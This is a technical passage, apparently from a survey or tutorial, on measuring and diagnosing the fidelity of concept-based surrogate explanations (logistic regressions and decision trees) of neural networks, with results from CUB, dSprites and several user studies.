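Net2Vec's result of 24.5% on Task 1 is below chance. The three shapes are equally common, so a surrogate that always output "square" would agree with the network on about a third of the images. A method that reads concepts badly should score near that level, so the lower result suggests a fault in the set-up. One possible cause is that dSprites contains every combination of factors exactly once. If a surrogate had memorised which shape appeared at each position, size and rotation in training, a test image with the same position, size and rotation would show a different shape. The 75-point gap between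 Net2Vec and CME on this task is therefore weak evidence that CME is the better method. On CUB, where Net2Vec works normally, the gap is 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs.

With about 5,800 held-out photographs, the sampling error of a fidelity near 74% is only 0.6 points, so the spread of 3.1 points must come mostly from the fitting, for instance from which 15 photographs per species had concept labels. An analyst who builds the extracted model only once could easily get a fidelity estimate that is a few points off.

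All three CUB figures are below the 82.7% that the true labels would score. The bottleneck model is a separate network that agrees with the bird network largely because both are often right. Its 77.5% is therefore not an upper limit for a good surrogate.

CME's task accuracy on CUB was 70.8%. Combining this with its fidelity, by the same kind of counting as in the inequality above, shows that the extracted model gave the network's answer for 77–86% of the photographs the network classified correctly, but for only 21–60% of those it misclassified. People often want an explanation because the network made a mistake, so fidelity is worth reporting separately for the network's right and wrong outputs.

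### Locating the fault

Low fidelity can have three causes. The probes may predict the concepts inaccurately, the list may lack a concept that the network uses, or the surrogate may have the wrong form to express the rule that connects concepts and output. To tell these apart, the analyst can fit both the simple surrogate and a flexible one, such as a large collection of decision trees, to the network's outputs, using first the predicted concept values as inputs and then the true ones. The table gives invented fidelities for a clear case of each cause.

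| Fault | Simple, predicted values | Simple, true values | Flexible, predicted values | Flexible, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread concepts | 70% | 94% | 72% | 95% |
| Missing concepts | 70% | 72% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong form of surrogate | 70% | 72% | 93% | 95% |

The predicted values should be yes-or-no here, because continuous scores can leak information that makes up for a missing concept and hides that it is missing.

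The analyst replaces the predicted values of one concept at a time, starting with the concepts that have the largest weights, to find the probes whose errors lower fidelity the most. These probes may need more labelled examples or a different layer.

Inputs with identical concept values but different network outputs point to a missing concept. Suppose 40 photographs all show a red wing and a cone-shaped beak, and the network outputs "cardinal" for 30 of them and "tanager" for 10. A surrogate that uses only these concept values must give all 40 the same output, so it can match the network on at most 30. Comparing the two groups may reveal that only the 30 birds labeled "cardinal" have a crest, which the analyst can then add to the concept list. With 112 concepts, few photographs share exactly the same values, so the flexible surrogate is a more practical test.

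Fidelity may be low because the surrogate model has the wrong form. A tree may succeed where a regression fails, or the other way round, and adding the product of two concepts to a regression can raise its fidelity.

Real cases often mix these faults, and then correcting one may bring little until the analyst has corrected another.

A drawback of this test is that replacing a probe's output with the true value can lower fidelity even when the probe has described the network correctly. This happens if, for example, the network mistakes a brown wing for a red one and names the bird accordingly, and the probe also outputs "red". Such a drop suggests that the network and the probes share the same mistakes.

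*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested concept replacement in bottleneck models on synthetic data with known faults, measuring error against the true labels. When noise in the inputs made concepts hard to read, replacing their values with the true ones repaired the output. Halving the error took 2 corrected concepts with moderate noise and 17 with extreme noise. When the data generator hid half of the necessary concepts, an error of about 13% remained even after every available concept was set to its true value. An error that falls to zero as concepts are replaced therefore points to misread concepts, while one that levels off early points to missing concepts. Letting examples of the same class have different concept values also raised the final error.

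These experiments kept the final classifier fixed while changing its inputs, which can spoil the test. On SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease images, correcting concepts made the output worse under three of the training schemes, possibly because the classifier had learned from continuous scores and now received zeros and ones. Refitting the surrogate after each replacement avoids this problem. Marking a concept "absent" when it is only out of view can also spoil the test. On CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, this alone raised the error more than sevenfold.

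### The replacement test on CUB

To find out why fidelity on CUB was low, Kazhdan and colleagues ranked the 32 concepts with the largest weights in their sufficiency test and replaced the top concept's values with the true ones in the training and test photographs. They refitted the surrogate, then repeated the process with the top two concepts, and so on. With all 32 replaced, the surrogate predicted the right species in over 96% of held-out photographs, up from 70.8%. They concluded that the necessary concepts are not learnable from the photographs. They also argued that the network must owe its 82.7% accuracy to other information and is therefore not concept-decomposable.

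However, the 96% is a task accuracy. By the inequality above, a model with that accuracy can agree with this network on at most 86.7% of photographs. Replacement made the extracted model more accurate, but the experiment did not measure whether it also made the model agree with the network more often.

The cleaned labels are a bigger problem. Each species has its own combination of them, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls a "concept profile". This helps explain why 32 concepts nearly identify the species. A lookup table using all 112 would get every species right, so the 3.6% that the logistic regression missed is due to the fitted regression rather than missing information.

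These labels allow a perfect decomposition of the bird network. Suppose p runs the network, takes the species it outputs and looks up that species' 112 concept values, and q looks up the species that has those values. Then q(p(x)) = f(x) for every photograph, so fidelity is 100%. This p also predicts all 112 labels correctly in 82.7% of photographs, so the labels are at least that learnable, and concepts can support a higher task accuracy than the bottleneck model's 75.7%. The decomposition explains nothing, because p already contains the network's answer. But it shows that CME's 74.4% measures how well its particular probes and surrogate worked, and doesn't prove that the network is impossible to decompose with these labels.

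The same labels can make a model misclassify a bird when it predicts a concept correctly. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. *A Closer Look* found that its model identified the terns with white underparts correctly when it predicted black underparts, but could misidentify them when it predicted white.

The evidence does favour Kazhdan and colleagues' view that the network relies on more than visible wings and beaks. Saralajew and colleagues trained concept predictors on CUB, froze them, and tested how well another classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the scores came from a standard ResNet50, which can combine evidence from the whole image. When each score could draw only on a small patch of the photograph, accuracy fell to 43%, close to the 37.5% achieved using the original marks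 for each photograph. In concept embedding models, a variant of the bottleneck model that represents each concept by a list of numbers, the concept scores barely changed when researchers covered the relevant body part.

So the extra accuracy comes mostly from features outside the patch, which may well include cues to the species as a whole. CME's probes could also use such features, so part of its 74.4% probably comes from them, and the bird network may depend on the named concepts even less than that figure suggests. The comparison is inexact because the original marks are noisy and a yes-or-no mark leaves out shades of colour that an image can contain. A direct test would fit the surrogate to the network's outputs using the original marks and patch-based probes, and report its fidelity.

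### Random concepts can give high fidelity

A high fidelity needs as much scrutiny as a low one. An extracted model can match a network almost perfectly with concepts that mean nothing, and Schmalwasser and colleagues show how. Suppose the activations a of a layer have d entries but vary in only m independent ways, so that a = Uz for some list z of m numbers. Take K random directions as the rows of a matrix P, and call the scores s = Pa "concepts". If K is at least m, it is practically certain that z can be recovered from s, and

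a = U(PU)⁺s

where (PU)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes multiplication by PU. For example, let the activations always have the form (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂). The arbitrary scores s₁ = a₁ + a₃ and s₂ = a₂ − a₃ equal 2z₁ + z₂ and −z₁. Therefore z₁ = −s₂ and z₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, and two meaningless scores have restored all three activations.

A logistic regression on the scores can then reproduce a linear output layer exactly and reach a fidelity of 100%, as it can with as many independent probes as activations. Here it needs only m concepts, which may be far fewer than d. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface, in which case the result holds only approximately. The number of random scores needed to preserve distances on such a surface grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, according to a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections.

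To test this, they drew random directions, froze them and trained a sparse linear classifier on the resulting scores. As the number of directions grew, accuracy approached that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, CUB and Elements, predictors trained on real concepts were only marginally more accurate than predictors trained on the same number of random directions. They measured accuracy on the true labels, but the algebra concerns the network's own outputs, so it applies directly to fidelity. The algebra requires continuous scores. Rounding them to yes or no destroys the exact inverse, and only a test with random concepts will show how much fidelity remains.

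Their fixed rule on Elements exposed bad concepts that a fitted classifier had hidden, which suggests a similar check for surrogates. The analyst can fit q̂ to predict the network's outputs from true concept values, freeze it, and then run it on the predicted concept values. If its fidelity is much lower than that of a surrogate refitted to the predicted values, the refitted surrogate has adapted to something other than the named concepts. This may only be the probes' ordinary errors, so the analyst should also check concept accuracy.

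### Complicated surrogates can hide the work

A surrogate can also raise fidelity through computation of its own that is too complex for a reader to follow. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) found this in evaluations of methods that discover concepts. These methods show the user a few concepts per class, with an importance score for each. One of them, ConceptSHAP, measures how well the explanation accounts for the network by training a second neural network to rebuild the activations from the concepts. This second network has about a million weights, which the user never sees.

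Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate stands for the mental arithmetic a reader has to do, so it should be as simple as possible. It should also use everything the explanation contains, including the importance scores, and match the network's output for all classes. Their measure, SURF, just adds up the concepts:

score of class i = Σ αᵢₖ · (value of concept k for class i)

where αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives to the concept. Nothing in this surrogate needs training. SURF compares its class scores with the network's, and also compares the probabilities:

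distance = (1/2n) · Σ |p − p̂|

The sum runs over all inputs and classes, and the distance lies between 0 and 1. If the network gives two species probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the surrogate gives 0.9 and 0.1, they agree on the top class, but the distance is 0.3.

They checked the measures themselves by randomising an explanation. They started with a perfect explanation, made from the output-layer weights of a ResNet50 that sorts photographs into about a hundred object categories. They first randomised the importance scores, then the concept directions as well. The table shows how often each surrogate's top class matched the network's.

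| Evaluation | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

Under ConceptSHAP's evaluation, a meaningless explanation scored far higher than a perfect one. The evaluation for ICE, another discovery method, ignores the importance scores, so randomising them made no difference. When importance was random, SURF's agreement measure also barely changed, but its distance measure rose from 0 to 0.862. Top-class agreement, which CME also uses to measure fidelity, would have missed nearly all of this damage to the explanation.

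In a comparison of seven discovery methods with five concepts per class, a sparse autoencoder had the smallest distance, 0.195. ICE matched the network's top class in 98.9% of photographs but had a distance of 0.628. On a network that estimates age from faces, the sparse autoencoder was off by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. This may be too harsh on some of them. SURF uses importance scores as weights, so a method that reports scores on another scale will get the probabilities wrong even if it ranks the concepts sensibly. SURF also works only at the final layer.

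A logistic regression on predefined concepts is simple enough to serve as an explanation, as long as the reader sees all its weights. If a report shows only the five largest weights per class, the analyst should set the others to zero and measure fidelity again. The flexible surrogate from the fault-finding test helps diagnose low fidelity, but its own fidelity does not measure how faithful the reader's explanation is.

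### Average agreement can miss what makes the network good

Networks and simple models often agree on the easy inputs, and these can dominate an average. Eshbaugh measured this for networks that predict numbers, where a natural equivalent of fidelity is the share of variation in the network's output that a linear surrogate g reproduces:

λ = 1 − mean[(f(x) − g(x))²] / variance of f(x)

For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92. The network explained 87% of the variation in the true costs, a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78%, and the surrogate explained only 67%. The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour but not its advantage over the linear model.

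The surrogate's shortfall is suspiciously large, though. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same examples, a linear correction would add the full 11-point difference to the network, raising it from 87% to 98%. Training is unlikely to have left such an easy gain unused, so part of the difference may come from fitting and testing the models on different examples.

In a second experiment, which does not depend on this comparison, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, leaving out the districts with the highest and lowest incomes. In the middle-income districts, λ was about 0.65 and the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the highest-income districts, λ was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 smaller than the network's. Fidelity could stay about the same while the relative error changed because λ compares the surrogate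 with the network, not with the actual prices. In the lowest-income districts, λ fell to 0.289, so a single figure for the whole data set would also have hidden where the surrogate stopped describing the network.

Suppose a classification network is right on 95% of inputs and a simple model fitted to the true labels is right on 90%. If they differ only on the 5% that only the network gets right, the simple model has a fidelity of 95%, although it learned nothing from the network. An analyst can detect this by fitting such a baseline and measuring the surrogate's fidelity only on inputs where the baseline and the network disagree. The simple model in this example would score zero on those inputs.

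### What completeness guarantees add

The fault-finding test can show that one flexible surrogate does badly, but a better one might still exist. The model completeness error avoids this problem by definition, since it is the smallest error that any surrogate could reach with the given concepts. Nobody can try every surrogate, so Kůr and colleagues derived an upper limit for it. They add a decoder D, which tries to rebuild a layer's activations from the concept values, and pass the result through the rest of the network, g. This gives

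completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error

The fidelity error is the root mean squared difference between the network's original outputs and those from the rebuilt activations. The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by g is one possible surrogate, so the best surrogate cannot be worse. In the second, L is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in the activations. If L is 3 and the decoder's root mean squared error is 0.1, the fidelity error is at most 0.3, and at least one surrogate is that accurate.

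In practice the limit is loose. On a ResNet50 with 5, 25 or 50 discovered concepts, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Much of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. Surrogates trained directly on the concept values reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so the decoder was already close to the best Kůr and colleagues could find.

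The guarantees are meant for discovered concepts, which often come with a decoder, but the inequalities do not depend on how the concepts were obtained. An analyst with predefined concepts could train a decoder to reconstruct the activations from the probes' scores. A small reconstruction error would show that the scores contain enough information and that low fidelity must be due to the surrogate. A large error proves little, because the decoder may be failing to reconstruct details that do not affect the output.

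The limit applies to the inputs used to measure the error, and the surrogate it guarantees may be far too complicated to read. The limit also holds whether or not the directions are meaningful. Random directions that restore the activations exactly have a reconstruction error of zero, and therefore a completeness error of zero.

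## How logistic regression and decision trees compare in practice

Kazhdan and colleagues fitted both decision trees and logistic regressions, but their fidelity results do not separate the two. Evidence on which surrogate works better must therefore come from other studies, none of which matches CME's set-up exactly.

### Fidelity on the same birds

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree for CNN*, compared a linear surrogate with a tree on CUB. Both used concepts discovered by ICE instead of a predefined list. ICE approximates the activations of a layer, here the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50, as a sum of a few directions:

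a ≈ s₁d₁ + … + s_c d_c

The direction dⱼ represents concept j, and the non-negative strength sⱼ measures how much of that concept a photograph contains. The reader learns what a concept means from five photographs in which it is especially strong.

ICE's linear surrogate reuses the network's output layer. If uᵢ is that layer's weight vector for species i, the surrogate gives concept j the weight uᵢ·dⱼ, so it needs no fitting. Mutahar and Miller replaced this surrogate with a CART tree, up to ten levels deep, fitted to the network's outputs. They tried 5 to 30 concepts and 4 to 14 species, with ten groups of species for each combination. The table gives the averages.

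| | Fidelity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 97.8% |
| Linear surrogate | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| Tree | 78.7% | 78.7% |

The linear surrogate was better on average, but with only five concepts its fidelity fell to 20% or less in the worst cases, while the tree's stayed above 50%. Neither surrogate improved much with more than 15 concepts.

The ten-point gap may not carry over to an extracted model like CME's. The network's last step is linear, so a linear surrogate that takes continuous strengths from just before that step as input already has the right form. Each tree also had little training data, only 120 to 420 photographs, because CUB has about 30 training photographs per species.

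The linear surrogate's failure with five concepts is probably also weak evidence about logistic regression. Five directions cannot rebuild the activations well enough to distinguish many species, and ICE does not adjust the weights to compensate. A fitted regression could adjust them, as the tree did.

### What people could predict

Mutahar and Miller also tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 102 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and discarded incomplete responses and those that took less than ten minutes. This left 35 people for each surrogate. After three practice examples, each person saw six photographs, each with an explanation covering four species and 15 concepts. They had to choose the species that the network would output, and guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

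| | Linear | Tree | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 62.8% | 74.7% | 0.02 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.0001 |
| "I am satisfied" (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| "Sufficiently detailed" | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.02 |
| "Complete" | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.06 |
| "I understand" | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| "I trust the system" | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.55 |

Both groups took about the same time (p = 0.39). They differed by an average of 0.7 correct predictions out of six photographs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 23 percentage points. The two significant ratings are weaker evidence, because neither would remain significant after correcting for the five ratings tested.

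With only six test photographs, another selection might have given a different result. Some of the benefit may also come from the tree putting everything in one diagram, since the linear explanation listed the concepts separately for each species.

People predicted the network's outputs better with the tree, even though its average fidelity was ten points lower. That gap overstates the disadvantage the tree's readers faced, because this experiment used only four species, and both surrogates matched the network best in that setting.

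### Measures of readability

The 2018 paper *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* calls one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. This differs slightly from what Mutahar and Miller measured, because a reader who applies a surrogate perfectly can still mispredict the network. If a surrogate has a fidelity of 90% and a reader applies it correctly to 80% of inputs, the reader's predictions are guaranteed to match the network's on only 70%.

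Experiments with people are expensive, so analysts often count parts of the surrogate instead. For a regression, they count the non-zero weights. For a tree, they count the leaves or calculate the average path length:

average path length = Σ (share of inputs that reach the leaf) · (depth of the leaf)

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes the runtime operation count, a measure that applies to both models. It is the number of steps a person has to carry out mentally, which are sums and products for a regression and yes-or-no tests for a tree.

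How many weights or tests a reader has to check depends on the question. Suppose a logistic regression for the 200 CUB species has five non-zero weights per species. To work out which species the model predicts for an image, a reader may have to check all 1,000 weights in the regression, but only about eight tests in a well-balanced tree. To see what favours "cardinal" over "sparrow", the reader needs only ten weights in the regression, but in the tree has to find every leaf for either species and compare the paths.

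In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested which properties of a tree make it hard to use. Their 69 participants, who were computing students and specialists, were shown trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. Question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question, mattered most. When people classified an animal, greater question depth significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves mattered less, and mainly for questions that already required a deeper leaf. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most inputs end at shallow leaves.

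The kind of question also mattered. People classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time, but were right only 87.7% of the time when asked which properties would have to change to put an animal in another class. The hardest task was finding an unusual property of a class, such as being flightless for a bird. Data-mining experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%. A surrogate that is readable enough to check one output may therefore still be hard to use to find what is odd about the network.

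### Both models on the same predefined concepts

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a decision tree with a sparse linear classifier for choosing a robot arm's next skill, such as opening a microwave, during household tasks. For each task, they fixed a list of 11 to 21 concepts, such as "bread inside microwave", and trained linear predictors to read them from the activations of an unchanged image network. The tree, which was up to seven levels deep, and the classifier received the same concept scores for the current and previous steps. Both learned to copy an expert's choices, so the results measure task performance instead of fidelity to a network.

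The completion rate in the table is the share of a task's steps that the model gets through before its first wrong choice.

| Task | Linear: completion | Tree: completion | Linear: non-zero weights | Tree: average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away fruit and snacks | 100% | 94.9% | 143 | 3.2 |
| Heat bread | 79.7% | 84.6% | 96 | 3.8 |
| Serve cola | 87.3% | 95.1% | 119 | 4.1 |
| Brew coffee | 18.2% | 37.1% | 152 | 5.8 |

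The tree did better on three of the four tasks and doubled the linear classifier's completion rate on the coffee task. However, its completion rate on that task had a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs. The completion rate also magnifies small differences, because one early mistake ends the count.

The tree's paths are short, but the whole tree for coffee has about 55 splits, which makes it much harder to read than an average path. The linear classifier was hardly sparse, with an average of 19 of the 22 possible weights for each skill non-zero in the bread task. A stronger penalty would have left fewer non-zero weights but might have reduced accuracy. When Wen and colleagues kept only the linear classifier's most important concepts, it needed about 12 of the 14 for cola, whereas the tree used about eight.

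A tree also makes it easier to trace a mistake to one concept, whereas in a linear model many concepts can each contribute a little to the same mistake. Wen and colleagues look for the path to the right skill that shares the most splits with the path taken. The concept at the split where the two paths separate is the first one to check. In one case, the robot chose to open the microwave although the bread was already inside. The score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the tree's cut-off of 0.578, and raising it to 1 gave the right skill.

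The cut-offs can be hard to interpret. In another case, the tree treated a cabinet door as open if its score was above 0.29. A score of 0.35 therefore counts as open, even though it indicates that the door is more likely closed, and a reader who sees only "cabinet door open" at that split will misread the rule. Rounding the scores before fitting, as recommended earlier to limit leakage, also avoids this problem.

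### How many concepts people can handle

Regression explanations can be long. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted logistic regressions with an L1 penalty to the outputs of a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. One explanation for "bedroom" contains 37 concepts. The largest weight, 4.2, belongs to "bed", which makes sense, but "sky" has a weight of 1.3 and "coffee table" has a weight of −1.5.

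On Mechanical Turk, 125 people then received either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images per class without concepts. Participants who received concepts marked the ones they could see in a photograph. The page calculated a score for each of four classes from these marks, and the highest-scoring class counted as the prediction.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
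|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When explanations used more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of them, but their predictions were about equally accurate. The explanations' small advantage over example images could easily be due to chance, because individual scores varied widely. When participants were asked to weigh simplicity against fidelity, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

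Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. The evidence for this limit comes from participants' preferences, the time they took and how well they recognized concepts, since the accuracy of their predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The limit may be too high for a printed explanation, because readers would have to do the arithmetic that the study's web page did for participants.

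The experiment used only photographs for which the regression, given the true concepts, agreed with the network. Marking every concept correctly would therefore have produced 100% correct predictions, so every error came from misjudging which concepts were present. Piltaver and colleagues' participants received each animal's properties in a table and classified almost all the animals correctly. Mutahar and Miller's participants had to judge the concepts from photographs, and even with a tree they got about a quarter of their predictions wrong. The groups and tasks differ, but the pattern suggests that people often find it harder to recognise concepts than to follow a small surrogate. Showing the predicted concept values next to each input should therefore help with either a regression or a tree.

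### Tables as an alternative display

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with two kinds of rules and with single-hit decision tables, in which exactly one row applies to each case. People answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with the tables, and found them easiest to use. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) describes the tasks as credit-scoring problems. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had not used any of these formats before, and the output was always yes or no.

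An analyst can convert a decision tree into a table without fitting another surrogate. Each path through the tree becomes a row, with a column for each concept and a dash where the path does not test that concept. Fidelity stays the same because the rules have not changed. A tree with ten leaves gives a table with ten rows, but with hundreds of leaves, neither the tree nor the table is easy to read.

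### Language models as readers

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models in place of human readers, which made it practical to test 24,560 combinations of data, classifiers and explanations. The main model, GPT-4o-mini, received a description of a text-classification task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In some versions, it also received examples with the classifier's outputs. It then had to predict the classifier's outputs for new texts, without an explanation for each one.

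In experiments by Poché and colleagues, explanations made no clear difference when the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", probably because GPT-4o-mini could classify the texts without them. Explanations clearly helped when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". Adding explanations of individual examples to the general explanation did not help further.

They used these scores to rank five methods of discovering concepts. The same method came first with GPT-4o-mini and with two Gemini models. In the main experiment, two methods ranked below giving no explanation. Explanations that were both more faithful and less complex tended to rank higher, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently.

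These explanations were lists of important concepts, so the results do not show whether a tree or a regression is easier to use. An analyst could adapt the test by giving some language models the tree and others the weights, with the class names hidden. However, a long table of weights tires people but not language models, so this test may underestimate how much a short explanation helps people. A small test with people should follow before anyone relies on the result.

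*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) relates concepts to a language model's outputs without fitting a surrogate. It presents a tool for examining one discovered feature at a time. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, for example, the tool shows how a news classifier labels the texts that activate the feature, and how the probability of each class changes with the feature's strength. This can reveal errors linked to a single feature, but describing how several features combine would require a regression or a tree.

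### Unstable weights and unstable trees

A small change in the data can alter either surrogate considerably, even if its fidelity stays almost the same. In a regression, this usually happens because concepts are correlated. For example, if red wings and crests always occur together and the best fit needs a combined weight of 4, weights of 4 and 0 produce the same outputs as weights of 2 and 2.

An L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, since 4 + 0 = 2 + 2, so the choice between them is arbitrary. An L2 penalty is lower for the equal split, since 2² + 2² is less than 4² + 0². This is more stable, but if ten concepts always occur together, each gets a weight of only 0.4 and all ten look unimportant. Renard and colleagues describe this as a known bias, in which the weights of correlated features shrink as the group grows.

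Real concepts are rarely perfectly correlated, but the weights become unstable long before that point. In an ordinary linear regression with two concepts whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This is 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 for 0.99. Logistic regression behaves similarly.

The choice of images can also change which concepts get large weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene network with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. The top concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" had a large weight only in the Pascal explanation. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Some of the changes may also arise because the two collections label different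 concepts. An explanation fitted on one collection may not hold for other images.

Decision trees are unstable because they choose one split at a time. Suppose a sample contains 50 birds that the network calls cardinals and 50 that it calls sparrows. Of the cardinals, 45 have red wings and 44 have crests, and each feature also occurs in five sparrows. A second sample is identical except that two cardinals with red wings and no crest are replaced by two with a crest and no red wings. The table shows how much each split would reduce the Gini impurity.

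| First split | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Red wing | **0.320** | 0.289 |
| Crest | 0.304 | **0.336** |

CART would split first on red wings in the first sample and on crests in the second. Each branch would then contain different photographs, so the lower splits could change as well. Mutahar and Miller mention this problem in CNN2DT, an earlier method for growing surrogate trees from a network's labelled features. Its trees changed structure with the number of training examples.

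Surrogates have an advantage here over models of the real world because the network can label as many new inputs as the analyst can collect. More inputs reduce the effect of chance, but when two concepts are almost interchangeable, small changes in the inputs can still change which one the surrogate uses. The analyst can refit the surrogate on, for example, 50 random samples of the inputs and report the range of each logistic regression weight, or how often each concept appears in the tree's first split.

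Combining related concepts also helps. Renard and colleagues group features by subject, and they also form groups automatically in which every pair of features has an absolute correlation of at least 0.9. For a regression, the analyst can then report each group's total contribution. In the example of red wings and crests, the combined weight is 4 however the regression divides it between the two.

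### Choosing a surrogate

If one model has clearly higher fidelity on held-out inputs, an analyst who has fitted both can start with that one. If their fidelities are close, the analyst can choose based on the number of classes and concepts, how the concepts interact and what the reader needs. The numbers in the table are rough guides, because the studies behind them are small and mostly cover four to fourteen classes.

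| | Logistic regression suits | Decision tree suits |
|---|---|---|
| **Classes** | Dozens or hundreds, if readers look at one class or compare two at a time | Up to about ten, so that the whole tree stays small |
| **Concepts** | Many that each add some evidence, with no more than 8 to 32 shown to the reader | A few decisive ones, with most paths three to six splits long |
| **Interactions** | Few, or known in advance so that the analyst can add them as products | Several, where the effect of one concept depends on another |
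| **Readers** | Analysts who want to know how strongly each concept favours a class | People who need to predict or check individual outputs |
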